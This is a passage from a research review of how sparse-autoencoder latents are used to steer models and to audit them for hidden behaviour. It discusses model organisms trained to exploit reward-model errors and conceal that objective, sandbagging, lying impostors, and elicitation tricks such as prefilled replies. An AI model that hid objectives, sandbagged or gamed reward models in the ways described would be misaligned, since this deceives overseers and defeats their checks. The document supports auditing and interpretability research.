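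They then compared all 4,005 pairs of dictionaries using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable dictionary also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The version published at ICLR, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds a test that shuffles the steering scores. In that test, the probability that chance alone would produce such a correlation is 0.0002.

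The relationship is therefore real but weak, and it varies with the dictionary. Among dictionaries with about 50 latents active per token, the correlation was 0.54. With about 520 active, it was −0.22, though that figure could easily be due to chance.

These figures compare averages over whole dictionaries, so they can help a researcher choose which dictionary to download. They don't show whether latents with clear labels steer better than latents with vague ones within the same dictionary, which a researcher screening candidates needs to know. The poor match between input and output scores for single latents gives some reason to doubt that they do.

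The 2025 version also claims that interpretability stops mattering once the best steering latents are selected, because the correlation falls to −0.07. But this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage *gain* from selection. A dictionary that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could vanish even if the more interpretable dictionaries still steered better after selection.

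### Selecting latents as a group

Scoring latents one at a time can't show which ones steer best together, because the best set may not consist of the individually best latents. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested steering with sets of latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The three tasks were changing a text's sentiment, removing toxicity, and choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge. They ranked latents by four kinds of activation contrast and steered with the top 100, 200 and so on up to 1,500. As they added latents, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell.

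They also kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way beat the original top 100. With that many attempts, a few would probably do so by luck, so this is only modest evidence that the ranking is poor.

When a feature splits into several latents, a contrast may rank one of them highly and miss the others. Their remedy takes the top-ranked latents and adds those with the most similar decoder directions from a larger pool, giving less weight to the less similar ones. Success rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, but the typical gain was about 1.2 percentage points. The largest was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3% on removing toxicity with Llama. Adding neighbours seems worth doing because it takes almost no extra work, but it won't make up for a bad list of candidates.

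Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses latents by what a push would do to the rest of the dictionary. The method, DESSIRT, records how often each latent is active in two sets of texts. For a latent active with probability $p_A$ in one set and $p_B$ in the other, it measures the difference as

$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A)+H(p_B)}{2}$$

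where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the latent will be active. If the latent is equally common in both sets, $j$ is zero. It is largest when the latent is always active in one set and never in the other. DESSIRT adds up $j$ over all the latents and uses the SAE's own weights to estimate how a small push along each decoder direction would change the total. A latent can therefore rank highly even if it is equally common in both sets, provided that pushing it moves many other latents the right way.

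Morise first used this to make models ask particular types of question, such as questions about a claim's scope. On Gemma 2 9B, steering beat a written instruction for five of seven types. For scope, the steered model asked the right type of question up to 92.5% of the time, versus 25.5% with the instruction. The steering figures are the best over a range of strengths, so they somewhat overstate how well steering works.

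The safety test used harmful and harmless replies to harmful requests to select ten latents in Llama 3.1 8B, then steered the model with them on jailbreak prompts. A grader scored the replies on eleven safety measures, each out of 5. The best version of DESSIRT scored at least 4.84 on ten of the measures, but everything else in the comparison, including the unsteered model, scored at least 4.38 on those ten, so there was little room for improvement. The choice of latents is more interesting, because six of the ten responded to remarks like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", which few people would look for in a search for safety latents. The other four responded to dangerous content or to phrases that open a refusal or an acceptance.

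### Damage to other abilities

A latent can pass the coherence limit and still make the model worse at everything else. An early measurement of this came from O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Fewer than 100 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents were active on two or more tokens of the refusal. They fixed candidates at a value of 12 and measured refusals on 250 test questions. At least five latents raised the refusal rate, and they chose the strongest for the main experiment:

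| | No steering | Safety instruction | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

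The screen clearly found a latent that causes refusal. But with the latent set to 12, the model also refused most harmless prompts in the same test set and lost more than half of its mathematical ability. Refusals don't explain the lower knowledge and mathematics scores, because the model never refused a question in those tests. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction don't explain them either, because O'Brien and colleagues added the reconstruction error back. A written safety instruction worked slightly better than steering against multi-turn attacks, with almost no loss of ability.

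The experiment held one latent at a high value on every token of every prompt, including the mathematics problems. Later methods disrupt the model less. The CC-Delta defence against jailbreaks made four models safer and lowered scores by no more than 10 points on any of its ability tests. Steering with OpenAI's assistant-persona latent removed nearly all misalignment without making replies incoherent. Fluency changed very little when Liu and colleagues added neighbouring latents, and Morise's steered replies were highly fluent.

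The losses in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment are therefore not typical of all SAE steering. But a fluent model can still make arithmetic errors, so fluency scores don't rule out such losses. A loss of 10 points would also be a lot for a developer to accept. A screen should include a short test of knowledge and arithmetic for the shortlisted candidates, which would take far less computation than the screen.

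### Two latents that detected deception

*Among Us* (2025), a study named after a party game, is the clearest example of the gap between detecting a behaviour and controlling it. In its text version of the game, two impostors try to kill five crewmates on a spaceship without being found out. The models are told the rules and their role, but not how to deceive.

The study had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same factual questions after being told to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and chose the latents whose activations differed most as candidates. It then used AUROC to measure how well each candidate separated impostors from crewmates in the game. AUROC is the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

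A latent labelled as promoting honesty scored 0.967, and one for deceptive actions scored 0.851. Two latents for discussions of manipulation scored only 0.675 and 0.638, and several others related to honesty scored 0.5. One labelled as contexts involving deception scored 0.182, so it usually ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the score to 0.818 and make it a fairly good detector, so a latent with an unhelpful label can still be useful for monitoring.

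Steering with the top latents didn't make the impostors honest. Weak steering didn't change their play, and strong steering made them ramble about honesty and lose track of the game. Similarly, steering latents with deception-related labels failed to stop Llama from lying in the Secret Hitler experiments.

The trial was informal, however. The researchers tried several latents and strengths by hand and didn't report how often the impostors lied at each setting, so they could have missed a small reduction. The detection result may also be flawed, in a way the study acknowledges for its methods in general. An impostor's prompt states its role, so a latent could separate the two groups by responding to the role rather than to deception. If so, there would be little reason to expect steering with it to reduce lying.

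### Larger pushes and random directions

SAE directions can need larger pushes than difference-of-means directions (such as the refusal direction) without behaving much like random ones, though some sceptics argue that they do both. Suppose a behaviour depends on how far the activation extends along one direction, and the difference of means points exactly that way. A latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it needs a push five times as long for the same effect, and almost all of that push goes in unrelated directions, where it may do damage. But a random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would typically have a similarity of about 1/48 and need a push 48 times as long as the difference of means, or nearly ten times as long as the latent.

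The original AxBench results for Gemma 2 9B give the sceptics some support. Difference of means scored 0.32 at layer 20 and 0.16 at layer 31, ahead of SAE latents at both layers. Filtering the latents by output score put them well ahead, but only on the concepts that remained after filtering. These scores also use the best steering strength for each latent, so they don't show how strongly each one had to be steered.

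Liu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they tested both methods on the same tasks. Even without the added neighbours, SAE steering beat the difference of means in 20 of 24 cases. On removing toxicity with Llama, for example, the best SAE method succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the difference of means. The four cases where SAE steering lost were all on the knowledge task with Gemma. But SAE steering used large sets of latents in these tests, and a set can approximate a useful direction that no single latent matches.

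For single latents, the best evidence against the second half of the claim comes from the emergent-misalignment experiments, where the latents that Vetter and colleagues picked by hand caused far more misalignment than latents picked at random from the same top 200. If all SAE directions behaved like random directions, the choice wouldn't have mattered. But most of the hand-picked latents did nothing, so the sceptics' description may well be accurate for a typical latent and wrong for the few that a screen is meant to find.

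## Testing the search when the searcher does not know the hidden behaviour

In nearly all searches so far, researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, so they could recognise a relevant latent. A developer who suspects that a new model has an unknown fault can still rank the latents, but would have little reason to single out a latent for sarcasm near the top.

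An auditing game tests this harder case. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and to deny having it. A second group, the auditors, investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Since the first group knows the behaviour, it can score the auditors' conclusions.

### The reward-model game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, even when those scores are wrong. They trained it on invented documents describing about fifty systematic errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to replies that recommend films or remind people to vote. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit these errors and hide its objective. The documents also covered hiding,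 since one of the errors they described was giving a very low score to any reply that admits to such flaws.

Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. The interpretability audit looked at the latents active on the "assistant" token, which is part of the marker that precedes the text of each of the model's replies. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the SAE's training text included the invented documents. That must have made the dictionary more likely to contain a latent for the objective.

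Auditors could also find the objective without an SAE. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model errors. When the model continued a third-person description of an assistant, 11.4% did. At those rates, the chance of getting at least one revealing sample is 70% with a hundred samples of the first kind and 91% with twenty of the second. However, whoever wrote the replication's third-person prompt had already noticed something odd, because the prompt mentions an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes inappropriately and includes a request for the root cause. Auditors could also search the training data, where the invented documents describe the errors in plain words.

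A game with four teams can't show how much each tool contributed, because people differ in skill and nobody can play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start over any number of times. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. Many runs failed because the agent fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

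The gain from pooling is smaller than it looks, because four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time. An overseer who could recognise the right answer would need only four runs to reach that rate. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. It also developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

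### A latent found by people who knew the answer

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Their version exploited five errors they had left out of the second stage of training, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a collection of habits. After they trained it not to confess, the two sampling tricks that had worked on the original almost never worked on it.

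They then tried a public dictionary that had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each latent's strength on the assistant token over all the prompts from the second stage, and looked at the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of these, latent 30277, was active wherever the model exploited an error, such as when it put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places or recommended a film. It was also active on the invented documents.

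An auditor might not have recognised this latent. In the original Llama, it is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, but also on text about machine learning. Its ordinary label would probably have suggested chemistry to someone reading the list. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the connection because they knew which habits to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team in a real game.

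### Forty-three latents for concealment

An independent researcher later ran a more systematic comparison on the same model. The release includes 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher ran the replies through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over each reply's tokens, and encoded the averages with the public dictionary of 65,536 latents. The researcher then used a t-test to compare each latent's strength on the two kinds of reply.

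With so many tests, the usual cutoff of 5% could let through more than 3,000 latents by chance. The researcher therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 0.00000076$$

Forty-three latents passed, and the researcher describes them as more active during concealment. To see which differences came from the training, the researcher ran the same texts through the original Llama. These are the four latents that the follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, examines further:

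| Latent | Typical text | Difference in the deceptive model | Difference in the original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | Praise for the question, followed by a vague answer | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 6725 | Stock self-description, such as "As an AI language model" | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 33404 | Not described | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 57634 | Not described | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The original Llama had never learned to conceal anything, so its differences can only reflect the wording of the replies. Wording therefore seems to account for about half the difference in latent 53054 and perhaps all of it in 57634. Training seems to have produced nearly all of the difference in 33404 and most of the difference in 6725, which was about eight times as large in the deceptive model as in the original. (The follow-up describes 57634 as changing direction between the two models, which doesn't fit the positive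 values in both columns. It also didn't pass the correction.)

The result held up in another release of the data, but only when the researcher analysed the replies alone. When the researcher averaged over whole conversations, the difference disappeared. The researcher concludes that concealment shows up in the reply and not throughout the conversation, but the method could also explain the disappearance. Both conversations in a pair are identical except for the last reply, so averaging over a long conversation dilutes the difference. A paired test would largely cancel the shared part. The write-up describes the test as paired, but the published code runs a test for independent groups, in which variation between prompts counts as noise. The code also cuts texts off after 512 tokens. If the same limit applied to whole conversations, some of them would have been cut off before the reply began.

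One of the five latents listed as having passed the correction has a p-value of 0.0000045, about six times the cutoff. The model was also trained to conceal on the same 3,573 pairs, so the comparison may partly show how a model responds to text it was trained on. A control with 57,000 pairs about exploiting errors, without concealment, found no difference in these latents. This rules out the possibility that they distinguish preferred from rejected replies in general, but they may still be responding to familiar text.

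This search began with thousands of replies already sorted into concealment and confession, so it wasn't blind. Anyone who has the confessions doesn't need a latent to discover the objective. The 43 latents might still be useful for monitoring if they respond to concealment of other secrets, but checking that would require a test on a model with a different objective.

### AuditBench

To compare tools, researchers need many models with different hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained some copies of the model on chats that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit the behaviour. The simpler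 method only trains the model to imitate evasive replies, while the other, KTO, also penalises admissions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in each condition it got one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a grader checked whether any of them was right. With 16 runs per model, each tool had 896 attempts:

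| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. In the last three rows, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat, at about 35%, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that SAEs provided "little benefit on any target model type".

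That verdict depends on how they chose the latents. They ran 50 general questions through the target and took the 50 most active latents on each token at layer 50. Claude Haiku then removed latents for grammar and other low-level patterns, and scored how well the remaining labels on each token fitted a common theme. They discarded tokens that scored below 0.4 and gave the agent the labels from the rest. This procedure did not compare the target with the original Llama, although the team had both models and one dictionary for both. Ranking by activation strength alone favours latents that are active in any chat model. The result is fair evidence against giving an agent a list of the most active latents, but it does not show how well an activation contrast or attribution would work.

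The SAE tool helped in one case. Some of the models expressed scepticism whenever a user brought up specific laws on AI. For the version trained on documents and with the simpler anti-confession method, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat and in 8 of 16 with SAE labels about AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. This model was also one of the twelve the team had used to tune its tools, including the 0.4 threshold.

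In another case the agent failed even though the labels were good. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the tool returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better auditor than Claude Haiku might narrow it, so the benchmark measures the tools and the auditor together.

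### Looking for a secret word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used a better ranking and got better results from SAEs. They trained three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one answered as though it knew the user's gender. All of them denied having a secret. The score for latent $i$ was

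$$\bar{s}_i \,\log\frac{1}{f_i}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is its average strength on chosen tokens of the conversation and $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active in a large body of text. A latent with an average strength of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores 1.4. One with a strength of only 0.5 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 4.6. The formula thus moves rare latents up the list without any second model.

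A small language model then had to guess the secret from one conversation plus the top latents, presented either as labels or as the tokens closest to each decoder direction. On ordinary questions, adding the latents raised its success rate in most settings compared with the conversation alone. Latents selected the same way from the untrained model gave little or no help, so the improvement came from the secret. Tokens worked better than labels, as one would expect when the secret is a single word.

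On direct questions about the secret, SAEs still helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but prefilling the reply with words like "My secret is:" succeeded more than 90% of the time in both cases. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, in which case there may be nothing to find in the activations. The guesser in these tests also knew what kind of secret to expect, which made its task easier than the auditors' task in a game like Marks and colleagues'.

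### Innocent models

In all these tests, the auditor could assume that the target was hiding something. A developer can't assume this, and even a harmless model may well have a few active latents with alarming labels. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made their game at the UK AI Security Institute harder by giving the auditors five models, only two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three were innocent but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

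After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three innocent models to be sandbagging. Linear probes for deception pointed to sandbagging in one of the guilty models, but the probes also responded to the planted habits. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, and training on one correct test answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The auditors still classified only two of the five correctly, because some innocent models improved as well.

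The teams tried SAEs only after the game, when everybody knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues thought SAEs showed some promise but found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won with them. They warn that success when the answers are known is a poor predictor of success in a blind test.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Every hidden behaviour in these games came from deliberate training, which can leave traces that a natural behaviour wouldn't. For an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models almost entirely on conversations about the word. This biased the activations towards the secret word all the time and made methods that read them look unrealistically good. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

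AuditBench shows a similar effect in the prompting tools. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in 87% of runs on models trained on documents with the simpler anti-confession method, presumably because the models recited what they had read. On models trained on chats with KTO, no tool, including SAEs, improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points. These models may be the better guide to natural dispositions, which won't usually come with thousands of documents describing them. Planting a behaviour can also add unintended faults. An error in the first KTO data taught many of the models to write the user's next message after their own, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for the planted behaviour. The team later corrected the data and repeated the experiments.

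But a planted behaviour can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that direct training can hide sandbagging from anyone who reads a model's reasoning, because the model can sandbag without reasoning about it first. A model that had come to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes building test models through a process that could plausibly cause the fault in practice, such as cheating during reinforcement learning, so that their internal representations roughly match those of the models developers worry about.

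Released models also have hidden behaviours that nobody planted. A large automated search for prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Kane, Jiao and colleagues used this behaviour to test a method that doesn't involve SAEs in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). They trained the model on examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a small random share of the adapter's weights, on the theory that a model more easily learns what it is already inclined to do. When they updated 5% of the weights, Qwen's score for false claims about code was 64% of its score when they updated all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the prompt search had never found, the figure was 0%.

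This method requires the searcher to suspect a behaviour already, because somebody has to write the examples. But the same Qwen model could be used in a blind test of SAE searches. The prompt search has already revealed its hidden behaviour, which the organisers could withhold from auditors who hadn't read about it. They could also include a similar model without the behaviour, to measure how often the auditors report something that isn't there.

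## Where the researcher's expectations enter the search

Researchers don't choose which concepts an SAE learns. This is much of its appeal for safety work, because the dictionary may hold something that no researcher would have thought to look for. But to cut millions of latents down to perhaps ten, researchers have to decide at every step what to compare, what to count and what to keep. Even the auditors in a blind game, who don't know the hidden behaviour, have to choose prompts and decide which labels look suspicious.

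### What each choice assumes

Most searches involve several of the choices below. Each rests on something the researcher believed before looking at any latent.

| Choice | What the researcher must already believe | What the search then can't find | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | These situations bring out the behaviour | Latents that are active only in other situations | Repeat the ranking on unrelated text |
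| Negative prompts | They lack the behaviour and match in everything else | Latents that both sets activate equally | Change the comparison and see which latents stay |
| Target completion | This reply is a fair example of the behaviour | Latents behind other forms of the behaviour | Use many replies, all written by the model |
| Label query | The labels use these words | Latents with wrong or unexpected labels | Test some latents whose labels don't match |
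| Grader rubric | The behaviour looks like this from outside | Latents whose effects the rubric ignores | Grade the same replies with another rubric |
| Cut-off | Relevant latents rank near the top | Anything below it | Steer with a random sample from below |
| Name | The strongest examples show what the latent means | Uses of the latent that the name doesn't suggest | Read weak activations and test the name on new text |

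If a mistake in the prompts or the cut-off excludes a relevant latent, the later steps can't recover it, because they work only with the latents that remain. A bad name can be corrected later because the latent is still on the list.

The 44 prompts in the GPT-4o search show how much the choice of prompts can depend on what researchers expect to find. Wang and colleagues took them from the earlier study of emergent misalignment. Ten are about health, seven ask for advice on something unethical, five invite the model to talk about power, and only two are open-ended. The team found that activity on these prompts separated misaligned from aligned models better than activity on ordinary instructions. The prompts suited a model that had turned malicious, but they would have been a poor way to find a latent for quietly sabotaging code, because none of them gives the model a chance to do it.

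The grader's rubric was narrower still. The grader set aside replies that were refusals, incoherent, off-topic or obviously satirical, then rated the rest from 1 to 5 for how evil they were, and only a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If the question invited it, a wish for power didn't count as evil unless the reply endorsed harmful ways of getting or using it. A latent that made GPT-4o express a wish for more power without malice, or that only made it absurd, would therefore have scored zero.

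Wang and colleagues deliberately used a strict measure of malice. But when they tried 179 prompts covering more kinds of misbehaviour, different latents stood out. The toxic-persona latent produced illegal recommendations, a sarcasm latent could produce factual errors, and the latent for sarcasm in fiction had the strongest effect on absurd answers. All of these had already passed the test for malice, so a latent that caused only factual errors would have been dropped before the broader test.

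A latent's name can also carry the researcher's assumptions. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling a latent "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" based on its strongest examples. By Anthropic's grading, the median text on which that latent is active has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only very high activations, which the post estimates from a graph to be less than 10% of the total. One commenter replied that strong activations deserve more weight because they affect the output more. That is a fair defence of the name for steering, but a weaker one for monitoring. An alarm triggered by any activity in a "code error" latent would go off constantly on correct code, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

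A latent's name can also be broader than what the latent detects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a latent labelled as mentions of living rooms, which identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences, and the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. A researcher who found a "deception" latent using English prompts could easily give it too broad a name in the same way.

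### Asking Claude about itself

One of the searches on Claude 3 Sonnet depended on a single comparison question. Templeton and colleagues asked the model innocuous questions about itself and looked for the latents that were most active across them. They then dropped any latent that was also active on the comparison question, which had the same format but was about the weather. The remaining latents concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. They took this as a sign that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on familiar stories about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised.

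They urged caution about drawing further conclusions. A latent for dangerous AI may be active because the model is about to explain that its training made it harmless, and a latent for emotions may be active because the model is about to say that it has none.

The weather question is a good way to remove latents for the chat format and for questions in general. But it also differs from the other questions in a way unrelated to Claude, because it isn't about a person or anything else that could have feelings. A latent for emotions that is active whenever somebody asks how anyone feels would pass the weather filter and look like part of the model's self-image.

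Suppose the team had used "How does your neighbour feel about her job?" as the comparison, or a question about what a robot in a film wants. The list might have changed as follows:

| Kind of latent | Weather | Another person | A fictional robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, consciousness | stays | probably goes | probably goes |
| Robots, destructive AI | stays | probably stays | probably goes |
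| Ghosts, entrapment | stays | unclear | unclear |
| Anything specific to Claude | should stay | should stay | should stay |

Only the first three entries in the weather column are results. The rest is reasoning about what each question has in common with a question about Claude, and measurements could easily contradict it.

Using questions about a fictional robot as the comparison, instead of questions about the weather, would be stricter but wouldn't necessarily give a more accurate list. If Claude's representation of itself is built from stories about robots, the robot questions would activate the same latents, and the filter would remove what the team found. The weather comparison identifies what is active when the subject is Claude rather than something mundane, while the robot comparison identifies how Claude differs from a robot in a story. A researcher has to choose between them,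 and the resulting list can't show which choice was right.

The weather filter may have removed the most relevant latent. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that is active on a wide range of chat-format prompts and, in ordinary text, on dialogue and the notion of assistants. They suspect it is important to Claude's assistant persona. When they held it at minus two times its maximum, the model dropped the persona and answered more like a human. A latent active on nearly every chat prompt would also be active on the weather question, so the filter would presumably have excluded it from a list meant to describe how the model represents itself.

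The researcher could check how much the comparison matters with very little work. Each alternative question needs one run of the model, and the researcher can report which latents are selected in every comparison and which in only one.

### Ranking without the evaluation prompts

A variant of the GPT-4o search comes closest to testing these assumptions directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method had an unfair advantage because they began with prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour, so they repeated the ranking without those prompts. For each of nine misaligned models, they took 100 random examples from its fine-tuning data, ran them through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by their average increase in activation.

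| Latent | Rank with evaluation prompts | Rank with fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

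The four latents that steered most strongly towards misalignment all stayed in the top 100. If the new ranking had been random, each would have had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of landing there. Two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000, but they were among the weaker ones, with misalignment scores of 9% and 6%. So for this behaviour, the ranking didn't depend much on having the right prompts.

This removes only one assumption. The team still averaged over models they knew were misaligned, and still looked only at increases. They also knew which latents to look for, because the original search had identified them. Someone with only the new list would have had a hundred latents to read, and little reason to connect the two kinds of sarcasm at ranks 45 and 47 with robbing banks. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading the list might be enough to notice the persona latents. That may be optimistic,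 because most of the top 200 latents in the open models that Vetter's team studied were unrelated to alignment.

The larger gap is in the steering stage. Someone has to recognise a behaviour in the steered replies to find out which candidates cause it, and the grader could recognise malice only because its rubric described it. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how an unsupervised version would perform. A researcher could steer with each of the top 100 latents and have a language model describe, without a rubric, how the replies differ from the normal ones. OpenAI's later study of the assistant persona used GPT-5 in roughly this way, though only on latents that had already passed a misalignment test. The researcher would still have to decide which descriptions are worrying, but could do so after seeing them.

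### The case for an ordinary probe

A sceptic could object that most of this effort is unnecessary, because a researcher with labelled examples of a behaviour can train a probe directly on the model's activations, without a dictionary. The probe depends on the same choice of examples, but it isn't limited to the latents the SAE learned.

The evidence on detection mostly supports the sceptic. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising happy tweets or the names of basketball players. For each task, its SAE method picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. The study then tested whether someone who uses a validation set to pick the best of five standard methods would get better results by adding SAE classifiers to the choice. In ordinary conditions, an SAE classifier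 was picked on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. With partly wrong labels, and on text unlike the training data, plain logistic regression did better on average than the SAE classifiers.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. SAE classifiers that used each latent's maximum over the whole text beat probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of the datasets in that test. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also combined information from the whole text.

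In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user's request has harmful intent. They made the task difficult by wrapping some harmful requests in jailbreaks and including innocent requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on a test set with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. No single latent could fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

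Part of the reason is that an SAE's reconstruction of an activation loses some information. Ordinary probes that Smith and colleagues trained on the reconstructions also did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. As a result, the team reduced its work on SAEs, though it kept using them for exploratory debugging.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) suggests that messy data isn't the only cause of the gap. The benchmark uses artificial activations built from known features, so the correct answers are known. Ordinary probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE design. However, the probes had correct labels for up to two million activations and were tested only on the 4,096 most common features. A researcher looking for a rare form of deception has far fewer reliable labels and is looking for a feature that seldom appears.

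The comparison may come out differently when there are only a handful of examples. For a few of their case studies, Templeton and colleagues took the examples that had led them to a latent and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't make sense of the texts that most activated the resulting directions. Steering with these directions also mostly failed, even where steering with the latent worked. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no average advantage for SAEs with as few as two training examples, but the results don't conflict, because it measured classification, and a direction can classify examples well enough and still be hard to interpret.

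One result suggests that a latent can be less affected by a researcher's errors than an ordinary probe is. In the same study, the best latent for a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. A majority vote of three language models contradicted about 25% of them. On those disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a classifier on 128 latents, which did considerably better than an ordinary probe. This makes sense because a probe fits its direction to the labels, including the mistakes, whereas the labels can only be used to choose among latents whose directions are already fixed. The latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences, since its overall accuracy was about the same. This is only one dataset, and the ordinary probe had also exposed the bad labels.

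An ordinary probe should be the default for someone who already knows the behaviour and wants to monitor it. The case for a probe is weaker when the researcher wants to know what the behaviour consists of. A probe gives one direction and a score. The researcher can read the texts that score highest, but the probe doesn't separate sarcasm from toxic speech.

### Choosing the question without choosing the answer

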